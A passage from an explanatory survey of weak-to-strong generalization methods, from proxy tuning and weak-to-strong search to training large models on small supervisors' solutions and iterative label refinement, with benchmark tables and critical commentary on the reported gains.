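On a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1, large base models steered by small pairs reached nearly 0.7 for factual accuracy but gained less in helpfulness. Small base models steered by large pairs tended to gain more in helpfulness than in accuracy. So the facts came mostly from the large model's pretraining, and a small model's fine-tuning supplied only part of what makes a large chat model helpful.

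The accuracy figures depend heavily on GPT-4. In a check on 100 answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. The researchers examined 30 disagreements and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the same formula on standard benchmarks in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* and named it proxy tuning. They steered Llama-2 base models of 13 and 70 billion parameters with three kinds of tuned 7B model: a chat model, a programming model, and models fine-tuned for a single task. The table shows scores for the 70B model in per cent. The last column is the PGR calculated from the other scores, with the tuned 7B model as the floor and the directly tuned 70B model as the ceiling.

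| Small model's tuning | Test | 7B tuned | 70B untuned | 70B steered | 70B tuned directly | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.70 |
| Chat | GSM (arithmetic word problems) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 0.31 |
| Chat | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 0.27 |
| Chat | TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | – |
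| Programming | CodexEval | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 0.09 |
| Programming | DS-1000 | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | −0.21 |
| Single task | TriviaQA | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 0.95 |
| Single task | GSM | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 0.49 |

Liu and colleagues report that steering with the chat model closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned 70B models. The average includes a toxicity test, on which steering cut the share of toxic answers from 67.4% to zero. The 88% is measured from the untuned 70B model, which barely follows instructions, so it is not a PGR. Anyone using this method already has the tuned 7B model, and PGR measures how much the 70B model adds to it. With chat tuning, the 70B model added a good deal on open-ended instructions and much less on arithmetic.

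The TriviaQA result looks nearly perfect partly because the ceiling was low. When Liu and colleagues tuned the 70B model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, it scored 75.3. With that score as the ceiling, PGR falls to 0.35, but the LoRA training took about 15 times as long as fully fine-tuning the 7B model.

These small models learned from correct answers, human feedback or stronger models. The single-task models trained on about 88,000 trivia questions or 7,500 arithmetic problems with correct answers. Meta trained the Llama-2 chat models with RLHF. In the emulated fine-tuning experiments, the tuned versions of the first Llama models learned from users' conversations with ChatGPT. Steering passes the effects of that training on to the large model without tuning it, but the small model still needs a good source of supervision.

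### Access, vocabularies and speed

To use the formula, a developer needs the large model's score for every token. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3.5 showed scores for only the top five tokens and could not continue a partly written answer, so Liu and colleagues could test that model only on multiple-choice questions.

The models must also share a vocabulary so that their scores can be matched. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte. Llama-3.1-8B, steered by a pair of 1B models with a different vocabulary, consistently outperformed both the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B and the small tuned model.

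Running three models for every token also slows generation. Proxy tuning made the 13B model about 2.4 times slower than a directly tuned one, and the 70B model about 1.5 times slower. Running the models in parallel removed most of the delay but took three processors instead of one. Mitchell and colleagues had the small tuned model draft several tokens at once for the other two to check. The small tuned model and the steered model agree on most tokens, so this made steering about 2.5 times faster without changing the output.

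### Choosing between continuations

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, leave the large model's scores alone and use the small pair to choose between pieces of text:

1. The large model writes K continuations, each L tokens long, for each of W partial answers.
2. The small pair scores every candidate by its implicit reward so far, log π_tuned − log π_untuned.
3. The W best candidates go forward to the next round, until the answers are complete.

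With W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5, the small models compare 16 candidates every five tokens. They process the candidates as plain text, so the method works even if the large model has a different vocabulary and its token scores are hidden. But the large model has to generate far more text than the user sees.

In the first experiments, Zhou and colleagues tuned a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and used it to steer models with up to 8 billion. Search beat emulated fine-tuning by a wide margin at summarizing Reddit posts, and nearly matched direct fine-tuning of the large models. Emulated fine-tuning did better than search at making film reviews more positive, once the researchers had chosen the best β. They suggest that changing a review's tone mostly means swapping single words, such as "hate" for "love", while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text.

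Ready-made pairs of tuned and untuned 7B models can also steer large models that already follow instructions. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 16.0% to 20.1% for a version of GPT-3.5. The small tuned models scored only about 10%, so weaker models did improve stronger ones here. The gains are modest, though, and emulated fine-tuning improved these stronger models little, if at all. A good chat model already does much of what a small pair can teach an untuned model, such as replying to the question.

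### Training the large model on the difference

All these methods run extra models for every answer. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, instead train the change into the large model. They take a set of existing answers and minimise

L = E[ (1/|y|) · (γ · Δ_strong(y) − Δ_weak(y))² ]

Δ_weak(y) is how much tuning changed the small model's log-probability for answer y. Δ_strong(y) is how much this training changes the large model's log-probability for the same answer, and |y| is the answer's length. The loss is zero when Δ_strong = Δ_weak / γ, so training pushes the large model to match the small model's change when γ = 1, and to make a change ten times as large when γ = 0.1.

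Zhu and colleagues tuned Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with DPO and transferred the change to Qwen2-7B-Instruct. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the small model's win rate rose from 2.4% to 4.0%, and the large model's from 39.7% to 49.6%. Applying DPO directly to the large model gave a win rate of 39.3%. The researchers say they can't explain why the large model gained more than the small one. Part of the reason may be γ, since they got the best results in a separate dialogue test with values below 1, which exaggerate the change in the large model.

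The method did much less for a large model that had not been fine-tuned. When Zhu and colleagues transferred the whole difference between the 1.5B base and instruct models to the 7B base model, its Arena-Hard score rose only from 7.7% to 9.3%. They conclude that the large model first needs SFT on good examples.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes a method called ConG, in which the small pair writes the training answers. It picks each token by the score

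log π_tuned − (1 − α) · log π_untuned

With α = 1, this is the tuned small model. Lower values favour tokens that tuning made more likely, so the answers exaggerate the effect of tuning. The large model first trains on these answers with SFT. It then generates its own answer to each prompt and trains with DPO, using the small pair's answer as the preferred one.

The paper defends the ranking by arguing that the small pair's answers earn a higher implicit reward. Its proof drops an exponent α from the tuned model's probability, so it doesn't apply to the formula actually used. Measured rewards rose as α fell, but this reward comes from the small models and may not accurately measure the quality of a stronger model's answer.

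With a 3B model as supervisor, ConG raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard from 35.2 to 52.7, and Llama3-8B-Instruct's from 26.5 to 41.6. Plain SFT on the tuned small models' answers raised them only to 35.9 and 27.2. ConG also worked when the supervisor and student came from different families, because the student learns from text. The gains shrank as the supervisor became smaller relative to the student.

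However, the supervisors were not very weak. After its own tuning, each 3B model averaged higher on these tests than the larger student did before training. The preferences used for that tuning came from a much larger 8B reward model, which ranked the 3B models' answers. ConG therefore does without a reward model only in its later stages.

In Zhu and colleagues' main tests of weak-to-strong preference optimization, the large model trained on answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection with ratings from an AI model. When the *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* experiments replaced such outside answers with the small model's own, training with the method lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 35.2 to 25.6. This suggests that some of the original gain depended on the outside text as well as on the difference between the small models, though the experiments used a rival group's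 version of the method.

### Style, knowledge and reasoning

Most of the large gains were on tests of instruction following, while scores on knowledge tests barely changed. Weak-to-strong preference optimization lowered Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, from 69.9 to 69.4, and ConG lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 71.8 to 71.4. Both methods changed these models' scores on arithmetic problems by less than a quarter of a point. The one clear exception was TruthfulQA, where preference optimization raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score from 41 to 47. That test rewards a model for rejecting common myths, which may depend on caution as much as on knowledge.

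The words that proxy tuning promotes fit this pattern. On TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues found that the words that increased most came from phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". In arithmetic, steering changed the probabilities more on the left side of an equation, where the model sets up the calculation, than on the right, where it gives the result. Liu and colleagues infer that tuning affects reasoning and style more than factual knowledge. But once the left side is written, even an untuned model may be nearly certain of the result, in which case steering could hardly change its probability.

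Arithmetic scores rose sharply when the large model was untuned. In one example, Llama-2-13B gives a wrong answer without showing any steps, while the steered version works through the problem step by step and gets it right. Chat models already write out their steps, which would explain why their arithmetic scores hardly moved. Steering with the small pair seems to have brought out an ability the large model already had.

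Programming is different because the small model had learned new material from extensive further training on code. Steering raised the larger models well above their untuned scores, but in three of the four comparisons the small programming model did better alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger amount of general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised. When the small model has the useful knowledge, it may be better to use that model directly.

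A small pair can still pass on some new facts. For the GPT-3.5 test, Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on news articles they had retrieved to match the test questions, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Steering GPT-3.5 with this pair raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, a small but statistically significant gain.

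## Training on a weaker model's worked solutions

Steering with small models did little to improve arithmetic in chat models that already wrote out their steps. To improve a strong student's reasoning, researchers more often fine-tune it on a weaker model's worked solutions. The student can learn more from a worked solution than from a yes-or-no label, because most of the steps may be right even if the final answer is wrong, and even a poor solution can teach the student to lay out its work. However, a worked solution also exposes the student to more mistakes that it might copy than a label does.

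The confidence loss from the 2023 experiment doesn't carry over to free-form solutions, so researchers needed another way to identify good solutions without an answer key.

### Keeping solutions whose answers match

In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) used agreement between two models in place of the answer key. They worked mainly with MATH and with GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The strong student was Meta's base model Llama2-70b, and the smaller models Gemma-2b, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b served in turn as the weak supervisor.

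As in the 2023 experiment, the weak supervisor first trained on half of the questions with correct solutions (7,000 for GSM8K and 6,000 for MATH). The student received only the questions from the other half. The first stage then had four steps:

1. The weak supervisor writes a solution to every question.
2. The student solves the same questions after seeing four of the supervisor's solutions in its prompt.
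3. The researchers keep the questions on which the two final answers match.
4. The student trains on the supervisor's solutions to those questions, on its own solutions, or on both.

In a second round on GSM8K, Yang and colleagues compared answers from the student trained on the supervisor's solutions with answers from the student trained on its own solutions.

An answer that both models give is more likely to be right, because a word problem has one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose the supervisor gets 25% of questions right and the student 56%, their mistakes are unrelated, and two wrong answers match 6% of the time. Both models are then right on 14% of questions (0.25 × 0.56) and share a wrong answer on 2% (0.75 × 0.44 × 0.06), so about 88% of their matching answers are right. Agreement is weaker evidence on yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers always match. If two models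 were each right 60% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, only 69% of their matching answers would be right.

On GSM8K, 88% to 92% of the answers that Yang and colleagues kept were correct, depending on the supervisor. GPT-4o checked samples of the solutions and found that 72% to 80% had no errors in any step, so some solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

The next table gives the student's GSM8K score after one round of fine-tuning on different sets of solutions. The "correct" columns use the answer key, so they show what a perfect filter would achieve.

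| Weak supervisor | Supervisor's solutions: all | Supervisor's: matching | Supervisor's: correct | Student's own: all | Student's own: matching | Student's own: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 29.0 | 42.9 | 46.4 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| Llama2-7b | 42.4 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Mistral-7b | 61.3 | 66.0 | 67.6 | 62.3 | 65.4 | 66.6 |

Filtering helped a great deal when the student trained on the supervisor's solutions, and worked nearly as well as the answer key. It helped much less when the student trained on its own solutions. With Gemma as supervisor, filtering them added only 0.6 points to the student's gain. The student also improved more from training on its own unfiltered solutions than on Gemma's correct ones. Only Mistral, which scored 59.5 by itself, wrote solutions as useful as the student's own.

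### The prompt did most of the work

The student's own solutions came from a prompt containing four of the supervisor's. With Gemma as supervisor, that prompt accounts for most of the improvement on GSM8K:

| Model and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama2-70b, question only | 12.36 |
| Llama2-70b, told to think step by step | 18.35 |
| Gemma-2b (weak floor) | 25.17 |
| Llama2-70b fine-tuned on all of Gemma's solutions | 29.04 |
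| Llama2-70b with four of Gemma's solutions in the prompt | 56.48 |
| Llama2-70b, best result of the first stage | 60.12 |
| Llama2-70b after DPO | 64.52 |

The final score is 39 points above the weak floor. Prompting alone accounted for 31 of those points, without changing the student's weights. The paper's PGR values imply a strong ceiling of about 72. PGR is 0.08 for plain fine-tuning, 0.67 for prompting and 0.84 after DPO.

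Putting four of Gemma's solutions in the prompt helped Llama2-70b more than fine-tuning it on 7,000 of them. The four examples show the student what a solution looks like, and it then does the mathematics itself. Fine-tuning on the whole set also trains the student to reproduce Gemma's mistakes, and most of Gemma's answers were wrong. Llama2-70b could evidently solve most of these problems already, so this is a clear case of elicitation. Prompting it with four correct solutions from the dataset would have been a useful comparison, and these were available, since Gemma had already trained on 7,000 of them.

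The choice of examples also affected the score. With four carefully selected examples from Gemma, prompting alone scored 64.06, about the same as the full two-stage method with random examples. Fine-tuning on the student's matching solutions then raised the score only to 64.75. Yang and colleagues do not resolve how to find such examples without an answer key.

They also report that prompting brought out most of what a newer model, Llama3-70b, could do on GSM8K and MATH, and that fine-tuning added little or made the model worse.

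### Using the supervisor's mistakes

The second stage of the method, preference optimization, uses the weak supervisor's wrong solutions as well as its right ones. The student writes ten solutions to each question. If at least six give the same final answer, the researchers treat that answer as correct. Otherwise, they discard the question.

In one question, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak supervisor left out the doubling and calculated 10 + 5 = 15. The student's majority answer was 25, which it reached both by arithmetic (2 × 10 + 5) and by setting up an equation. The training pair therefore marks one of the student's majority solutions as better and the supervisor's solution as worse. When the supervisor's answer matches the majority answer, the pair marks the supervisor's solution as better and one of the student's minority solutions as worse.

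With Gemma as supervisor, DPO on these pairs raised the student's score by 8.49 points, from 56.03. That starting score was slightly lower than the score from prompting alone, and the gain over the best first-stage student was 4.4 points. Yang and colleagues started DPO from this lower-scoring student, which had trained on both sets of matching solutions, because its solutions were more varied. Given ten attempts, it solved 85.1% of the questions at least once, compared with 80.1% for the student trained only on its own solutions.

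DPO raised the student's score from 62.62 to 66.19 when Llama2-7b was the supervisor, but lowered it to 62.40 when both solutions in every pair came from the student itself. Yang and colleagues argue that pairs made only from the student's solutions just train it to prefer the answers it already gives most often, while the supervisor's mistakes give it new errors to avoid.

Another possible explanation is that the pairs taught the student to stop writing like Llama2-7b, whose solutions it had just trained on. This probably accounts for only part of the gain, because a student that had trained only on its own solutions reached just 63.76. It is unclear whether the wrong solutions had to come from a weak supervisor or whether any source of plausible mistakes would have worked.

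### Harder problems

The method helped much less on MATH, where the weak supervisors were rarely right. Gemma's answers matched the student's on only 448 of 6,000 questions, and Mistral's on 584. Yang and colleagues considered these sets of matching solutions too small, so they added random solutions whose answers did not match. As a result, only about 30% of the answers in the Gemma training data were correct, and about 25% in the Mistral data. Even in the Llama2-7b data, to which they added nothing, only 46% were correct.

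Plain fine-tuning on all of Gemma's solutions left the student at 10.0, below Gemma's own 11.6. Filtering brought the student above its supervisor, but the second stage gave mixed results:

| Weak supervisor | After the first stage | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 14.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma-2b | 14.2 | 11.6 | 16.0 |
| Mistral-7b | 14.8 | 13.4 | 17.0 |

ORPO is a form of preference optimization that also trains the model to reproduce the better answer. DPO only trains the model to widen the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, which can make both less likely. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that leaving this unconstrained can harm a model's performance on MATH. The test has 500 questions, so ORPO's gains amount to 5 to 11 more correct answers.

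On the two hardest levels of MATH, students trained with ORPO did better than the strong ceiling, which was Llama2-70b fine-tuned on 6,000 of the dataset's own solutions. This is a modest achievement, because the ceiling was only about 17.8 over the whole test, and the fine-tuning was evidently a poor way to bring out the model's ability.

The agreement filter favors easy questions, because both models have to solve a question for it to pass. Other researchers have tried repairing weak labels over several rounds on tasks outside mathematics, or training evaluators on easy problems and then using them on hard ones.

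Yang and colleagues also tried a setting closer to the one they expect in the future. Llama3-8b-instruct, a small chat model, supervised the base model Llama3-70b on OlympicArena, a set of olympiad problems in several subjects. They did not train the supervisor on any of the questions, although Meta had already tuned it to follow instructions. The supervisor scored 11.82%. Llama3-70b scored 8.63% when prompted with the supervisor's solutions, 12.46% after plain fine-tuning and 15.65% after both stages.

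The test has 313 questions, so the improvement over plain fine-tuning is about ten more correct answers (49 compared with 39). Each score has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so this is weak evidence that the method carries over to very hard problems. But this is the one case in which prompting alone failed, so the student did need further training here.

### Small supervisors that write out their reasoning

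The supervisors in these experiments wrote short solutions, sometimes only a line long. Developers have since trained models to reason at greater length through reinforcement learning on checked answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This takes a lot of computation for a large model, because it has to write all those attempts.

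Yuan, Xiao and colleagues tried to avoid that cost in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025). They used SFT to train larger models on solutions written by small models that had already been through this training. The supervisors were Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The students were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each supervisor wrote one solution to every training question from the three hardest levels of MATH.

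Yuan and colleagues tested the students on MATH and four other benchmarks. OlympiadBench has 675 olympiad problems, Minerva has undergraduate questions in science and mathematics, and AMC 2023 has 40 competition problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

A supervisor's reasoning training mattered more than its size. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 71.2 on MATH after training on solutions from a 1.5B supervisor trained with reinforcement learning. Solutions from a 32B supervisor without that training raised the same student's score only to 67.2. On AMC, the 32B supervisor outscored the 1.5B supervisor 42.5 to 27.5, but the student scored 40.0 after training on the 32B supervisor's solutions and 52.5 after training on the 1.5B supervisor's. Each AMC question is worth 2.5 points, so the gap between the students was five questions. Among supervisors without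 reasoning training, going from 1.5B to 32B made no meaningful difference.

The students' answers also became longer. On AMC, Qwen2.5-14B's average answer grew from 644 to 1,560 tokens, compared with 1,003 after reinforcement learning on the same model. Longer working is one plausible reason for the higher scores, but the two kinds of supervisor differ in other ways, since reinforcement learning also teaches a model to finish its solution and state one clear answer.

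The students' starting scores suggest that part of the problem was that the grading program couldn't recognise some of their answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14% on GPQA, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so ignorance alone is unlikely to explain its score. Much of its later improvement on that test probably came from giving answers the program could recognise.

### Right and wrong solutions

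Yuan and colleagues trained students on all of a supervisor's solutions, only those with correct final answers, or only those with wrong ones. These are average scores over the five tests:

| Student | Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Student before training | All solutions | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7B | 50.5 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
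| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

Even solutions with wrong answers improved every student by at least 13 points. The paper claims that they also worked better than the full set for the 7B student, but that student scored 43.8 after training on them and 45.6 after training on the full set.

One of the paper's examples suggests why a wrong solution can be useful. The problem is to count the sequences of up to ten subsets of {1, 2, …, 10} in which each subset contains the one before, and give the last digit of the total. In a sequence of length n, each of the ten elements can join at any of n positions or not at all, which gives (n + 1)¹⁰ sequences. The total is therefore 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰. The weak supervisor derived this sum but took the last digit of 5¹⁰ to be 0 instead of 5, and answered 0. The untrained student used a wrong formula, 3¹⁰, and answered 9. After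 training on the supervisor's solutions to other problems, the student set up the problem as the supervisor had, but avoided the arithmetic error and correctly answered 5.

A filter that checks only final answers would discard a solution like the supervisor's, although nearly all of it is correct. A fairly good supervisor's solutions still contain a lot of correct mathematics even when their final answers are wrong, which helps explain the results in the table but also limits what they prove.

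The mistakes did more harm when the supervisor was weaker. Training on unfiltered solutions from the 0.5B model lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH from 60.2 to 52.0 and on OlympiadBench from 25.6 to 16.3. When Yuan and colleagues kept only the correct solutions, the MATH score rose to 69.2.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

The paper's headline claim is that weak supervision can recover about 94% of the gain from reinforcement learning. This figure comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH after training with the 1.5B supervisor. The supervisor scored 59.0, the student 79.0, and the same student trained directly with reinforcement learning 80.2. Applying the PGR formula with the last score as the ceiling gives 20.0/21.2, or 94%.

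The researchers used the answer key to select only correct solutions for training that student. When trained on unfiltered solutions, the student scored 71.2 and recovered 58%. The 94% figure therefore depends on having correct answers during training, when weak-to-strong supervision is supposed to work without them.

The student trained on correct solutions averaged about 1.4 points higher across all five tests than the one trained with reinforcement learning. The lead came mostly from GPQA and the small AMC test, where the difference was two questions. Reinforcement learning did better on OlympiadBench, by 42.4 to 39.3. For Qwen2.5-14B, reinforcement learning had the higher average, by 54.7 to 53.2.

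As with PGR, a narrow gap inflates some of the percentages. On MATH, Qwen2.5-32B recovered 187.5% of the gap when trained on unfiltered solutions from the 14B supervisor. The supervisor scored 80.6 and the student 83.6, which implies a reinforcement learning score of 82.2, only 1.6 points above the supervisor's.

Training the 7B student on correct solutions took one twenty-fifth as long as reinforcement learning. However, the supervisors had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and the comparison apparently leaves out the time that took.

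### Where the supervisors learned to reason

Yuan and colleagues took their supervisors from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a project that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so this stage required an answer key but no solutions written by a larger model. The project used problems from MATH, so the supervisors had probably practised on many of the questions they later solved for the students.

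Correct answers therefore influenced the process twice, when the supervisors learned to reason and when the researchers filtered the solutions. Without the filter, correct answers affected the student only through its supervisor, which had learned from them. Yang and colleagues' supervisors had also trained on correct solutions.

Several of the "weak" supervisors were also smaller than their students but no less capable. The 7B supervisor averaged 50.5, while its student, Qwen2.5-14B, averaged 35.9 before training. Training on all of the supervisor's solutions raised the student to 50.0, so it only caught up. The 1.5B supervisor and its student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, are a better test because they started level on average, and the student finished about 15 points ahead even without the filter. Qwen2.5-Math-7B evidently had mathematical ability that it was not using before training.

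Later research supports the claim that students need to see reasoning written out. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the strong model is trained by reinforcement learning with very few examples, partly wrong rewards or no answer key. Some models quickly scored well on the training problems but gave reasoning that did not justify their answers, and they improved little on new problems. SFT on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning fixed this, but SFT on the same questions without the reasoning did not.

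But the benefit of long reasoning depends on which model wrote it. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares training on solutions from two large reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Students learned to reproduce R1's solutions more closely than gpt-oss's, but those trained on R1's did worse on new problems. The students picked up reasoning habits from the solutions, and removing the R1 solutions that most often branched into new approaches improved the results. A student can therefore fit a supervisor's solutions easily without learning much from them.

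### Passing on only what reinforcement learning changed

Imitation becomes a bigger problem when the student already reasons better than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) showed this with R1-Distill-7B, a student that scored 56.7 on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its supervisor, a 1.5B model, scored 51.3 after reinforcement learning.

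They first tried on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solution and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the supervisor's. The student gets guidance on its own text, including its mistakes, instead of copying finished solutions. But it still learns to behave like the supervisor, and its score fell to about 50.

Feng and colleagues then used the implicit reward from the steering methods, which here is the difference between the small model's log-probabilities after and before reinforcement learning. If Δ(y | x) is this difference for the student's solution y to problem x, training maximises

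E[Δ(y | x)] − α · KL(student, original student)

KL measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and α sets how heavily that change is penalised. The student learns to favour the steps that reinforcement learning made more likely in the small model, without copying that model's other behaviour.

The supervisor's own reinforcement learning had raised it from 28.5 to 51.3 on AIME 2024 and from 24.0 to 37.5 on AIME 2025. These are the students' scores before and after training on the difference:

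| Student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

Both larger students improved even though they were already better than the supervisor before training. This is stronger evidence of weak-to-strong transfer than most of Yuan and colleagues' results. AIME has only 30 problems a year, but the scores are averages over 32 attempts at each problem.

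In a separate comparison in the paper, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 processors took about 160 hours for the 1.5B model and 320 hours for the 7B model. Transferring the small model's improvement to the large one took another 4 hours on 8 processors. The 7B student outperformed a 7B model trained directly with reinforcement learning if the small model had trained for at least 600 steps. Counting the small model's training, the method saves about half the compute, far less than a 25-fold reduction, unless several students can share one supervisor.

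The reward is unreliable when the student's text is unlike anything the small models would write. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8 when trained on the first 2,000 tokens of each solution and 45.6 when trained on the first 6,000. Feng and colleagues suggest that the small models' judgments get worse later in a solution. A higher reward did not always bring higher accuracy, and the best value of α varied between pairs of models.

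Answer keys and a larger model also contributed here. The supervisor's reinforcement learning used checked answers. Before that, DeepSeek had trained the R1-Distill models on solutions from the far larger R1, so the small supervisor and the 7B student had learned much of their reasoning from the same strong model.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, combine the same kind of difference with the student's original scores. The result is the steering formula from proxy tuning, which here produces a target for training instead of the final text. Their student was Qwen3-8B, without its long-reasoning mode. These are averages over four competition-mathematics tests:

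| Model or training method | Mathematics score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-4B before reinforcement learning | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT on the trained 4B model's solutions | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the combined target | 51.8 |

The student eventually outscored its supervisor, but it started with a score of 17.0 against the supervisor's 48.8, so the supervisor was the stronger model at the outset. Most of the student's gain had already come from ordinary imitation.

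In another experiment, Yu and colleagues used only weaker models and no new reinforcement learning. They trained the 8B student using the difference between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, which passed on some of the benefit of a larger size. The student's average mathematics score rose from 17.0 to 23.0 and its programming score from 57.6 to 58.8. Nearly half of the mathematics gain came from one test, where the score rose from 9.0 to 20.1. The improvement was much smaller than with the trained supervisor, but the student surpassed every model used in this stage. However, Yu and colleagues note that Qwen's developers had already used models as large as 235B to train small ones such as the 8B.

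### Reasoning in turns

A weak supervisor can also contribute to a solution while the strong model is working on it. *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has two models take turns extending the same chain of reasoning. During training, both are copies of one small model. One copy stays fixed and gives the final answer, while the other is trained by reinforcement learning to write passages that lead the fixed copy to the correct answer. A stronger model then replaces the fixed copy, without further training of either model.

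The small model only has to write something the larger model can use, which is a separate skill from solving the problem. Qwen3-4B solved 96.9% of 128 MATH questions alone. Its accuracy fell to 93.0% with an untrained 1.7B helper and to 89.8% with a helper trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. With the Allspark helper it was 96.1%, one question fewer than without any help. On 128 logical-reasoning questions, the Allspark helper raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.8%, two more correct answers. The training therefore stopped the helper from doing harm but brought little benefit at this scale. Liang and colleagues had also used these questions to choose which version of the helper to test.

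Results with much larger models look better. Liang and colleagues trained Inkling-Small, a model with 276 billion parameters, on visual puzzles from the public training set of ARC-AGI-2, again rewarding correct answers. They tested it on 96 other puzzles from that set, with three attempts at each. With its help, the best score of the larger Inkling model rose from 78.1% to 81.6%. Accuracy also rose for two models from other developers. Kimi K2.6 gained 11.5 percentage points, and Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 17.7 points at a medium reasoning setting and 5.2 at the full setting.

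Some of the gains with Kimi and Nemotron may not come from the helper's advice. In the paired runs, the software ended the reasoning and prompted for an answer, even if the models had reached the length limit. A model working alone had to stop and answer unprompted, so it could lose points by never finishing. Testing an untrained helper in the same paired setup would have shown how much of the improvement came from training.

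## Repairing or skipping weak labels over several rounds

Yang and colleagues' agreement filter favoured easy questions, and other filters for weak labels do the same. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports this effect on MATH, using a filter that has the weak supervisor answer each question ten times and keeps the questions on which enough of the answers agree. As the filter became stricter, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on the dataset's five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

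The paper reuses the discarded questions by training the student on the supervisor's consistent answers and then having it answer each discarded question several times. The student's consistent answers join the training set, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on the combined set. When Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, the student scored 75.2 with all the weak labels, 80.3 with only the consistent ones and 81.5 after the student's labels were added. With a pair of DeepSeek models, the scores were 62.4, 71.1 and 72.9.

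Most of the improvement came from the filter; relabelling added less than two points. These results are the best from several filter settings. The PGR of 120% for Llama 3 is also less impressive than it looks, because the weak floor and strong ceiling were less than six points apart.

### Iterative label refinement

This method revises the labels only once. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) revises them over several rounds and has the weak supervisor check each change. The student proposes a new answer, and the supervisor only has to choose between it and the old one, which is usually easier than writing a good answer.

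In most of their experiments, the first weak labels come from a small model trained on correct answers to the other half of the questions, as in the 2023 experiment. A second copy of the small model learns to compare answers by training on pairs, each with a correct answer and a poorer one that the first copy wrote partway through its own training. Both copies therefore depend on the same set of correct answers.

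Each round has five steps:

1. The researchers split the labelled questions into two halves and fine-tune a copy of the student on each.
2. Each copy answers the questions in the half it has not seen.
3. The comparison model chooses between the current label and the new answer.
4. The winning new answers replace the old labels, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset. If more than 15% win, the researchers use the ones the comparison model was most confident about.
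5. A fresh copy of the strong base model trains on the whole updated dataset.

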